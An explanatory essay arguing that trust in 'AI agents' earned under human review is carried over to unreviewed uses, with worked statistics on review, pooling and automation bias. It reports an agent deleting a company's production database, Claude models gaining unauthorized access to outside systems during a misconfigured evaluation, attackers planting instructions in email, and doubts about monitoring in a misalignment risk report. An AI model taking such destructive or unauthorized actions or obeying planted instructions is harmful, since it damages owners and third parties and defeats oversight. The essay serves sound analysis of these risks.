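# How shared labels such as "AI agent" carry trust from checked to unchecked uses of AI

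## What does it mean for a label to carry trust?

An AI agent is, roughly, an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with software tools. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, with access to files, web browsers, email or databases. Companies sell many products called "AI agents" that do very different work. People who have seen "AI agents" do well at one job may expect them to do well at the next. The worry is that most of this good experience comes from work that somebody checks, and that the shared name leads people to expect the same of work that nobody checks.

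A coding agent might have two jobs. In the first, a developer asks it to fix a bug. The agent proposes a change, and the developer reads it, runs the tests, and accepts or rejects it. If a mistake turns up later, the developer can go back to the old version. In the second job, the same agent has the password to the company's live database, and it deletes a set of records without anyone knowing beforehand.

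Both jobs have real counterparts. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells developers to check the agent's pull request (a proposed code change) thoroughly before merging it. If a project requires approvals, the user's own approval does not count, so a second person has to review the change. Automated workflows, which may have access to secrets, do not run by default until someone clicks to start them, but a project can turn that safeguard off.

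The second job resembles what happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the company had given Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent hit a problem with its credentials and deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. That single command erased the production database and its backups, and PocketOS had to restore from a three-month-old copy.

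A checkpoint is a step at which a person or a test can stop or reverse an AI system's output before it does lasting harm. The developer's reading, the tests, the second reviewer and the saved old version are all checkpoints. The deletion at PocketOS had none. Railway's interface accepted the command without asking for confirmation, and Railway kept the backups on the volume that the agent deleted. The two jobs can use identical software, but they differ in their setting, meaning the task, the permissions, who checks the output and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

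### Trust and reliance

The terms used here come from research on autopilots, factory controls and similar machinery. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act.

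Trust makes people more likely to rely on a technology, but *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists convenience, orders from an employer and the lack of an alternative among the other reasons people use one. Surveys suggest that use can rise while trust falls. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports this pattern in a survey of more than 49,000 developers. The share who trust the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% to 33% in a year, according to Tech.co's *Survey*. In a Harris poll of 800 senior executives for the software company Dataiku, 86% said they rely on agents in daily workflows, and 72% would approve an agent's critical decisions even if they couldn't review the reasoning, according to Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*

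A company may drop a review step because reviewers are expensive, not because it trusts the agent. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticize software engineering studies for often equating trust with how readily developers accept generated code. Acceptance is a measure of reliance, and relying on code carries little risk when someone will review it.

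Philosophers disagree about how much trust a person places in something they monitor. On one view that Baltes and colleagues describe, a person who monitors something can be disappointed by it but not betrayed, and so does not really trust it. The developer who reads every line would then hardly be trusting the agent. Even if that view goes too far, the two jobs call for different amounts of trust, because a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of the developer's time, while a bad deletion may destroy the database owner's business. The developer has learned from experience that the agent is worth using when its work is reviewed.

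### Trust that is right on average

Lee and See describe trust in automation in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. It is functional when a person has different expectations for different functions of one system, and temporal when those expectations change with conditions.

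Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose an agent gets 98 of every 100 code changes right and 78 of every 100 database clean-ups, and a firm gives it equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 88%. A manager who expects 88% from "the agent" is right about the total, but ten points too low on the code and ten points too high on the clean-ups. These errors don't cancel, because underestimating the agent on code wastes some reviewing time, while overestimating it on clean-ups leads to lost data.

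If code changes rise to nine jobs in ten, the overall success rate rises to 96%. A manager who judges the agent by that average now overestimates its success rate on clean-ups by 18 points, although the agent has not become any better at them. The larger the share of safe work, the more the overall rate overstates how well the agent does the rest.

This manager lacks functional specificity. A manager with poor resolution might instead expect 90% on code and 86% on clean-ups, which ranks the two jobs correctly but puts the gap between them at four points when it is actually twenty.

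The example compares how often the agent gets things right. Removing a checkpoint need not change that rate, but it changes how many of the mistakes take effect (the next section gives the arithmetic). Calibration therefore has to mean that trust matches reliability in the setting concerned. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) uses the term in much this way, for judgments that track capability under the conditions users actually meet. A single global trust score cannot reveal the manager's mistake, yet the paper notes that much research still asks people for one.

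### The argument in four premises

The claim that a label carries trust then comes to this:

1. People and institutions hold some of their trust at the level of the label. They have expectations of "AI agents", and not only of a particular agent at a particular task.
2. The record behind that trust, meaning the successes and failures people have observed, comes largely from settings with checkpoints.
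3. People also apply the label to systems in settings without checkpoints.
4. Those who trust do not correct for the difference.

Therefore their trust in the unchecked setting exceeds what the evidence warrants.

The conclusion is about evidence, so an unchecked agent might still turn out to be excellent. Baltes and colleagues report a distinction from philosophy between well-grounded trust, which matches the facts, and justified trust, which rests on good indications. A person can have either without the other. If someone trusts an agent with the database because its code changes were reviewed, and nothing goes wrong, their trust was well-grounded but not justified. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no single definition of "appropriate" trust in the field.

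The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that trust in the label starts out about as high as the checked record supports. If people trust agents less than that record warrants, they could fail to correct for the missing checkpoints and still not trust unchecked agents too much. This is plausible, since only a third of developers trust the accuracy of AI tools.

On the first premise, Lee and See give a reason to expect trust at the level of a label. Judging by category takes less effort than analysing a system, and people already do it with one another. For example, they trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the role. In a survey of more than 600 technology executives by Harvard Business Review and Workato, an integration software company, 6% said they fully trust agents with essential business processes from end to end (Fortune, 2025).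 The survey shows that executives will answer questions about "agents" in general, but not whether those answers guide anyone's decisions. Lee and See also review research on trust between people, which found no reliable relationship between how much someone trusts in general and how much they trust a specific person.

The best direct evidence goes against the argument. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks and gave ratings from 1 to 5 after each. They trusted the agent least (3.10) when it drafted and sent an email to a professor, and this was also the task where they most wanted to approve the action first (4.65). Checking which file to hand in for a grade had higher stakes, but the students could verify the answer, and their trust did not drop in the same way. They adjusted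 their trust to the task, and roughly to the features that matter here, which are whether others would see the action and whether anyone could undo it.

That counts against premises 1 and 4, at least for people who watch the agent work. The study was small, and its participants were technically able students who used invented documents and a test email account in a single session. It shows specificity but doesn't settle calibration, because it measured how successful the students thought the agent was, not how reliable it was. Because they all used the same agent, OpenClaw, the study also can't show whether a good experience with it would have raised their trust in other products called agents.

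Usage figures in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) make premise 2 plausible. The paper covers nearly a million tool calls, the single actions that agents take through software, from customers building on Anthropic's models. Nearly half were in software engineering, about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound on the involvement Anthropic could observe, though customers may also review work in ways it cannot see. Counting by action also gives extra weight to long coding sessions. The figures come from one company in late 2025 and early 2026, and they describe what agents were doing, which is not quite the same as what people had in mind when they formed a view of agents. About a quarter of the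 actions had no visible human involvement, so there is also some record of unchecked use.

Premise 3 is the easiest to establish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used products, all called agents, and placed them on a scale of autonomy from level 1, where the user directs and decides, to level 5, where the user only observes. Command-line coding agents required explicit confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands. Browser agents typically stopped only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, and Perplexity's Comet gave users no way to intervene once it had started. Several business platforms let an incoming email or a database change start an agent with no person involved.

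The remaining premise, premise 4, matters most to the argument and has the least support. PocketOS is an awkward illustration of it, because the company's founder, Jer Crane, had not decided to let an agent work on live data. The task belonged to the staging environment, and he put more of the blame on Railway, whose access tokens worked across environments. Someone who knows that an unchecked setting calls for more caution can still fail to correct because they are mistaken about which setting the agent is in, and the label need not have contributed to that mistake.

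### Product, model and word

The report on PocketOS names three things that a reader might trust less afterwards: the product Cursor, the model inside it (Claude Opus 4.6), and the category "AI coding agent". The argument above is about the category, which is easy to confuse with the product or the model.

When the product stays the same, past experience is evidence because it comes from the same software. But one product may have several settings. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code requires users to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. ChatGPT Agent answers questions and acts on websites through a single interface. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not foresee which requests will have consequences outside the chat.

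A shared model is a weaker link but a very common one, since nearly all the products in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A flaw in the model may well appear in every product built on it. But safety also depends on the planning, tools, memory and policies that each developer adds, and Staufer and colleagues found safety documentation specific to the agent, rather than the model, for only four products. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) argues that trust in these systems also draws on the reliability of the infrastructure and devices that deliver them. At PocketOS, the infrastructure allowed a wrong command to cause the loss of a database.

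Two products may share nothing but the word "agent". Salesforce's Agentforce is a platform for automating business processes, and ByteDance's Agent TARS operates a graphical interface, so success with one is almost no evidence about the other. If an experiment finds that trust spreads between two products that also share a maker or a model, the label may not be the cause. To isolate the label's effect, researchers would have to keep the system fixed and change only what they call it.

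### Who might be misled

Lee and See report that general expectations matter most when a situation is ambiguous and matter less as a person gains direct experience. If that holds for AI, people with the least direct experience of an agent should rely most on the label. Users see what the agent does and can adjust, as the students did. A manager deciding whether to drop a review step may know the agent only through colleagues' accounts and finished work that reviewers have already corrected. Such accounts can change behaviour. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the effect.

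Buyers often can't get the specific record. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in. The gap was widest, at 66%, for business platforms, where agents often run without anyone present. Buyers in that market must rely on the brand, the model's reputation and the word "agent".

Legislators can go wrong here without trusting any agent, because they have to write rules for a category. If their definition doesn't distinguish the reviewed code change from the unreviewed deletion, the same duties will apply to both. Rules written for the reviewed change would be too lenient for the deletion. After enough incidents like the one at PocketOS, legislators could just as easily make the opposite mistake and impose heavy duties on a tool whose every suggestion a developer already reads.

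## What does a good record under review show about use without review?

Suppose a coding agent submits 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. Reviewers stop 90 of the faulty ones and the other 10 go live. Developers spot 8 of those in time and restore the old version, so 2 do lasting harm. A manager who hears of 2 bad outcomes in 1,000 changes will probably think the agent very reliable. If the agent then does the same work equally well, but with no review and no way to restore the old version, all 100 faulty changes do lasting harm, fifty times as many as before.

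Call the share of work that is faulty the error rate, e, and the share of faults that review stops the catch rate, d. Escaped errors, the mistakes that get past review and take effect, then occur at the rate

e × (1 − d)

which in the example is 10% × 0.1, or 1%. If developers can undo a share r of the escaped errors, lasting harm occurs at the rate e(1 − d)(1 − r), here 10% × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. Without either safeguard d and r are both zero, and the rate of harm is simply e.

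In practice, d rarely falls to zero. Automated tests keep running after human review stops, and if they catch 60% of faults on their own, 40 faults get through instead of 100.

On the other hand, the formula assumes that review happens at the end, and a lot of supervision happens during the work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI looked at six months of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and more than half of the successful ones had needed at least one human intervention. Nobody knows how many of those would have succeeded without help. For work like this, e itself probably rises when people stop supervising.

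### Working backwards from the results

The manager in the example knows the rate of escaped errors and wants to know e. Three agents with very different error rates can produce the same results:

| Error rate (e) | Catch rate (d) | Escaped errors per 1,000 changes, with review | Escaped errors per 1,000 changes, without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 98% | 10 | 500 |

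(The table assumes that someone repairs each rejected change and ships it, so that 1,000 changes go live in every row.)

More data won't separate the three rows. After a million changes, the manager would know that the escaped rate is very close to 1%, but every row would still fit just as well. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different values of the unknown quantity produce the same observations, so a larger sample doesn't help determine it.

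The manager can conclude that e is no lower than 1%. To set an upper limit, the manager needs to know roughly what share of faults the reviewers catch. Since e equals the escaped rate divided by (1 − d), e is at most 5% if reviewers catch at most 80% of faults, but could be 20% if they might catch 95%. When d is high, a small change in it has a large effect on e. For example, raising d from 98% to 99% doubles e from 50% to 100%.

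One odd consequence is that careful review makes a clean record less informative about the agent. If the reviewers had been approving nearly everything unread, an escaped rate of 1% would be good evidence that the agent rarely makes mistakes. (Whether people do drift into approving things unread is the subject of the next section.)

The reviewers can make a better estimate than the manager because they see the rejected work. They can add the 90 faults they stopped to the 10 that surfaced later to get 10%. This figure may still be too low, because it leaves out faults nobody has noticed yet, or too high, because some of the rejected changes would have done no harm.

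A firm can estimate how many faults go unnoticed by having two people review the same changes without conferring. If each finds 90 faults and 81 of these were found by both, the second reviewer caught 90% of the first's. That suggests a catch rate of about 90% and a total of about 100 faults. If both tend to miss the same difficult cases, the true total is higher.

Medical researchers have known a version of this problem for decades. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites 1983 work by Begg and Greenes on verification bias, which can distort estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy when doctors send only some patients for the definitive test. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in 2017, and researchers now call it selective labels. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the usual example of bail. Courts can observe whether a defendant fails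 to appear or commits another offence before trial only if a judge has released them. Similarly, nobody finds out what a rejected code change would have done to a live system.

The usual corrections for a biased sample often fail here. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) discusses why this happens even when the data contain everything relevant to the earlier decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers the harder case, where a judge has information missing from the data, and derives only a range of possible answers for it. Getting a single answer requires two further assumptions: that among cases that look alike in the data, those with known outcomes are no different from the rest, and that some outcomes are visible for every kind of case.

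A firm that reviews every change to its payment system does not meet the second condition, because it has no unreviewed changes to learn from. It could make some safely by letting the agent work unreviewed on a copy of the system and then counting the faults.

### When the work changes as well

So far only the safeguards have changed, but a company that stops reviewing an agent often gives it different work at the same time, which also changes e.

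OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures what agents achieve without help in work that the company's own researchers gave them. In October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a success rate of 79% for checking on training runs and a failure rate of 75% for complex inference code, the code that runs a finished model for its users. A research lead who had only given agents the first kind of work, and expected the same success rate on the second, would overestimate it by 54 percentage points. These failures include every task that the agent did not complete successfully. Many are obvious and waste only time, so 75% is not the rate at which unreviewed inference code would do damage.

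Agents that fail at more than half of such tasks can still be well worth using if someone discards the failed work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. People outside the company mostly see the finished products, after researchers have removed the failures.

In OpenAI's figures, success rates also rose quickly between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But as The Rundown AI points out, the mix of tasks changed over the same months, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to hand over. A shift towards easier tasks raises the average even if the agents are no better, as in the earlier example of code changes and database clean-ups.

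The selective-labels problem also arises earlier, when researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. There are no agent results for the tasks they kept for themselves, and they presumably kept some because they expected an agent to do them badly.

#### Longer runs

An agent working alone usually takes many steps before anyone looks at the result. If each step has a 1% chance of an error and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 18% over 20 steps (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 63% over 100. If a reviewer caught nine in ten errors at every step, the chance of an uncaught error over 20 steps would be about 2%. Someone who has watched an agent get single steps right 99 times in 100 could therefore overestimate how reliably it will complete a long job alone.

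Real steps are not independent, though, and we can use OpenAI's figures to test roughly how much that matters. A task of four to eight hours is about as long as two tasks of two to four hours. If the two halves succeeded or failed independently, a success rate of 46% on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones, and the March figure of 23% would imply about 5%. The actual rates on the longer tasks were 35% and 13%, so the simple calculation looks too pessimistic for this work. Agents may notice and repair some of their own mistakes, or researchers may have been choosier about which long tasks they delegated.

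The time horizon, a well-known measure from the AI evaluation research organisation METR, is also easy to misread. It expresses the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do in hours of human labour. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) corrects the common belief that it shows how long an AI system can work independently.

#### Hostile inputs

The tasks in reviewed work mostly come from colleagues who want the agent to succeed. An agent that handles incoming email takes input from anyone, including people who plant instructions in a message and hope the agent will follow them.

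An average error rate over ordinary messages is of little use against attackers, because they choose the message. Suppose one phrasing in a million makes an agent forward confidential files. Ordinary mail will almost never contain it, but an attacker who has discovered it can use it every time. Others can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts will work is about 63%.

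The catch rate for honest mistakes also does not carry over to changes that somebody has designed to look routine. Reviewers who stop 90% of honest mistakes may catch a much smaller share of these changes.

#### Actions that nobody can undo

A record of mostly reversible actions contains little evidence about irreversible ones. In the Anthropic usage data described earlier, about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would contain about eight irreversible actions.

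If all 1,000 actions went well, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3% for actions in general. For irreversible actions, with only eight attempts, all successful, the limit is 31%. Eight successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of three in ten, though this doesn't mean that such a rate is likely.

Very large totals can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, a rate of about one incident per 120 million transcripts.

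That total includes many runs in which this kind of incident could hardly have happened. Only 9.2 million transcripts showed signs of internet access in a first scan. An earlier, narrower search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three of the four incidents, or about one in 47,000 transcripts. That rate is more than two thousand times the rate across the full total, and it is a better starting point for someone about to give a model internet access for similar work.

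### When it is right to borrow from other settings

Someone deciding whether to give an agent a new job has to estimate its error rate, and its record in other jobs is useful evidence. Products built on the same model share many of its abilities and flaws, so a model that often confuses American and European dates when it writes code will probably confuse them when it books flights.

Statisticians have a standard way of borrowing such evidence, called partial pooling. A hierarchical Bayesian model treats the error rates in different settings as related but not identical, and estimates each one from a mixture of its own results and the general average. In a simple version, if the agent has failed k times in n attempts at the new job, and its average error rate elsewhere is m, the estimate is

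(k + s × m) / (n + s)

where s is the number of attempts that the general average is worth. When settings closely resemble one another s is large, and when they differ a lot it is small.

Suppose m = 10% and s = 20. If the agent fails at two of its first five attempts, the raw failure rate is 40%, but the pooled estimate is (2 + 2) / 25, or 16%. After 40 failures in 100 attempts, the pooled estimate is 35%, because the new job's results now count for more than the agent's average elsewhere. Before any attempts, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% range from about 1% to 26%. So a manager with no experience of the new job can reasonably start from the agent's average elsewhere, as long as they remember how wide the range is.

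Hierarchical models work well in practice for testing AI systems. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a hierarchical model given only five trials per task on a group of questions from the science benchmark GPQA closely matched a reference based on 80. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates a comparison of two models on three tasks, in which a conventional method missed a real difference between the models. The paper recommends a hierarchical model because it dampens the noise from a task with few questions. Survey researchers have long used a similar approach for districts with few respondents, and *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI performance by category of task.

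How much a good record under review should raise trust in unreviewed use depends more on how many different settings the record covers than on the number of attempts in each. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times, and an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while the hierarchical calculation gives 7.3. Running the same tasks again would keep shrinking the first figure but would not remove the uncertainty from having tried only 20 tasks. Likewise, a company with a million reviewed code changes knows a great deal about code changes but very little about how different other work is.

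Partial pooling fails if the pooled results are outcomes after checking. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10% of its changes in each of five departments, and reviewers catch 90% of those errors. Each department then reports an escaped error rate of 1% over 10,000 changes. A sixth department plans to use the agent without review, and an analyst pools the other five to predict its error rate. Because the five agree so closely, their overall average gets a lot of weight, and the analyst predicts about 1% with a narrow range. The sixth department's error rate turns out to be 10%. More data from the first five would have made the analyst more confident in the prediction without making it more accurate.

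The analyst should have pooled the error rates before review, which average 10%, and then multiplied by (1 − d) for whatever checks the sixth department has. Simple hierarchical models like this one assume that nothing known in advance sets one group apart from the others, and a missing reviewer does set a group apart. People who form an impression of "AI agents" from other people's finished work risk making the same mistake informally, though a later section takes up the separate question of how people actually generalise.

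Benchmark scores mostly avoid this mistake, because graders mark the system's answers before anyone corrects them. They are therefore better evidence about unreviewed use than a count of customer complaints, but they still depend on what the graders count as success. METR (2025) tested an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a set of software tasks and found that 38% of its solutions passed tests written by the projects' maintainers. METR concluded that this kind of scoring overestimates what the model can do, because code that passes may still have missing documentation, inadequate tests or other faults that would keep a maintainer from accepting it as it stands.

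The most direct remedy is to collect a separate record in the new setting, starting where mistakes do little harm. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, describes how the robotaxi company Waymo began with safety drivers in a part of suburban Phoenix that had new roads and predictable weather. By June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles with no human driver, and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Miles with a safety driver would not provide this evidence about driverless use unless the company also counted what would have happened each time the driver took over.

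### What a conclusion of low risk rests on

The same reasoning applies to whether an AI company's models could cause a catastrophe. None has happened so far, but that could be because the models are well behaved, because they are unable to do that much damage, or because safeguards are stopping them. These explanations lead to different expectations about a more capable model with fewer safeguards.

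Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for each separately. Part of it concerns misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies in a model that its developers did not intend. The report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The first two claims are about e, and the third is about d and r. The report also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. One supporting argument is itself a case of borrowing, because it uses experience with earlier Anthropic models as evidence about the current ones.

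METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, the conclusion has to be argued again for each stronger model, and capabilities are growing fast. A conclusion based on good safeguards might have held for longer, though a more capable model could also get around them.

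Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so the methods' catch rate is unknown. If an assessment would probably come out the same whether the risk was low or moderate, a reassuring result is weak evidence that the risk is low. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. Those two judgments are compatible, since the risk could be low for reasons other than those the report gives.

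The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, METR saw examples that the public version leaves out, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Members of the public, like the manager who hears only about shipped code, saw less of the evidence and would have formed a more favourable view.

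Giving evaluators more access does not necessarily help the public much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgment largely on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to this arrangement because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and she doubts that anyone can develop safety standards while the evidence is kept private.

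## Do people keep checking automation that has worked well?

The calculations above treated the catch rate as fixed, but in practice it depends on people. A reviewer who has approved 200 good changes in a row may read the next one less carefully. If that happens, the track record keeps growing even though the reviews behind it catch a smaller share of errors. Psychologists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, at first mostly in simulated cockpits, and use two terms for it.

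### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking automation less than its actual reliability and the stakes warrant. The term usually describes someone supervising a machine that runs by itself, such as a pilot who stops looking at the instruments because the autopilot has flown well for hours.

Automation bias occurs when people who make decisions with the help of automated alerts or recommendations rely on them instead of looking at the evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, as when a developer merges a faulty change because an automated reviewer raised no objection. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation although other available information contradicts it, as when a developer applies a bad fix proposed by the reviewer despite a failing test.

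In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) also distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as close to complacency. A reminder to look at the test results may help a developer who skipped them, but not one who read them and decided that the AI was right anyway.

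### The cockpit experiments

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, and a share that alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at spotting the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one.

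This result comes from comparing steady with changing reliability, so it doesn't simply mean that people stop checking good automation. Perhaps steady automation gives people no reason to look again. If so, a coding agent whose rare mistakes are evenly spread might get less scrutiny than one that is obviously worse on some days.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without a computerized aid. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button at certain points on a map, and responded whenever a gauge went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were.

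There were 100 events. The aid stayed silent on six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

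Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses on the events that it handled well and losing about 6 on the twelve that it handled badly. The aid is worth having if every event matters equally, but not if a mistake on one of the twelve does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the others. An aid that is excellent on routine work and poor on dangerous work could therefore improve average performance and still do harm.

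The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events and its instructions were right 94% of the time, but they guessed about 81% and 82%. By the usual definition they trusted the aid too little, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. They gave these estimates after the session, when some had presumably noticed mistakes, so they may have trusted it more while they were using it. Even so, the finding complicates the argument about labels, because it means that people can check less carefully without trusting an aid too much. Developers who say in a survey that they are sceptical of AI tools may still review the output poorly.

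### Attention, experience and training

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. A person with several tasks has to divide attention among them, and a task that a machine appears to be handling is easy to neglect. Because the machine is usually right, this neglect usually does no harm, so the person gets little warning that they have stopped noticing its mistakes.

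The 1993 experiments fit this account. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. But competition from other tasks can't be the whole explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. Those tasks take much more effort than watching a few gauges. Someone may accept a machine's answer to avoid that effort, even when nothing else needs their attention.

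Experience does not reliably prevent people from relying too much on automation. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, occurred in teams as well as individuals, and persisted despite training or instructions. In a 1992 study of pilots described by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. A later study found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. For AI, the evidence on experience is mixed. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level less accurate at reading mammograms, but the less experienced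 ones were more likely to follow the suggestions.

Given the finding about teams, adding a second reviewer may help a company less than it hopes. Two people who both assume that the automated tests would have caught any problem will tend to miss the same faults.

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of merely supporting analysis, and when it doesn't give users a confidence level for each case. A coding agent usually delivers a finished change, which is a very specific recommendation. But a code reviewer can take an hour and run the program, whereas the students using the cockpit aid had a few seconds to respond.

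People can also rely on machines too little. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperforms human judgment. An agent's public failure might therefore lead people to check too much for a while. Conti and Romeo (2025), who reviewed research on automation bias in work with AI, are among several researchers who identify excessive trust as the main cause of that bias, but the cockpit students show that it isn't the only cause.

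### How much checking is enough?

Nobody should check a very reliable machine constantly. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that researchers can't call someone complacent merely for missing a failure. A person is complacent only if they check less often than the best possible strategy requires, and even someone who follows that strategy will miss some failures. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", Moray and Inagaki wrote in 2000, in a passage quoted by Aerossurance's *Complacency*.

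A simple case shows how to work out the best rate. Suppose a person looks in on an agent every T hours, and each look costs c. Faults occur at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, and each one does damage costing h an hour until the next look, when the person always finds and fixes it. On average a fault waits half an interval, so the total cost per hour is

c/T + λhT/2

Frequent checks make the first term large and infrequent checks make the second term large. The sum is smallest when

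T = √(2c/λh)

Suppose a check costs $20, the agent develops one fault per 100 hours, and a fault does $40 of damage an hour until a check finds it. The best interval between checks is then ten hours. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, the best interval doubles to 20 hours. So a good record does justify less checking, but a three-quarters drop in faults only justifies halving the number of checks.

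If the same agent moves to a job where each fault does $4,000 of damage an hour, the best interval between checks falls to one hour, at a total cost of $40 an hour. Someone who still checks every ten hours will lose about $202 an hour. The agent is no worse than before, but the interval that was best in the old job is now ten times too long.

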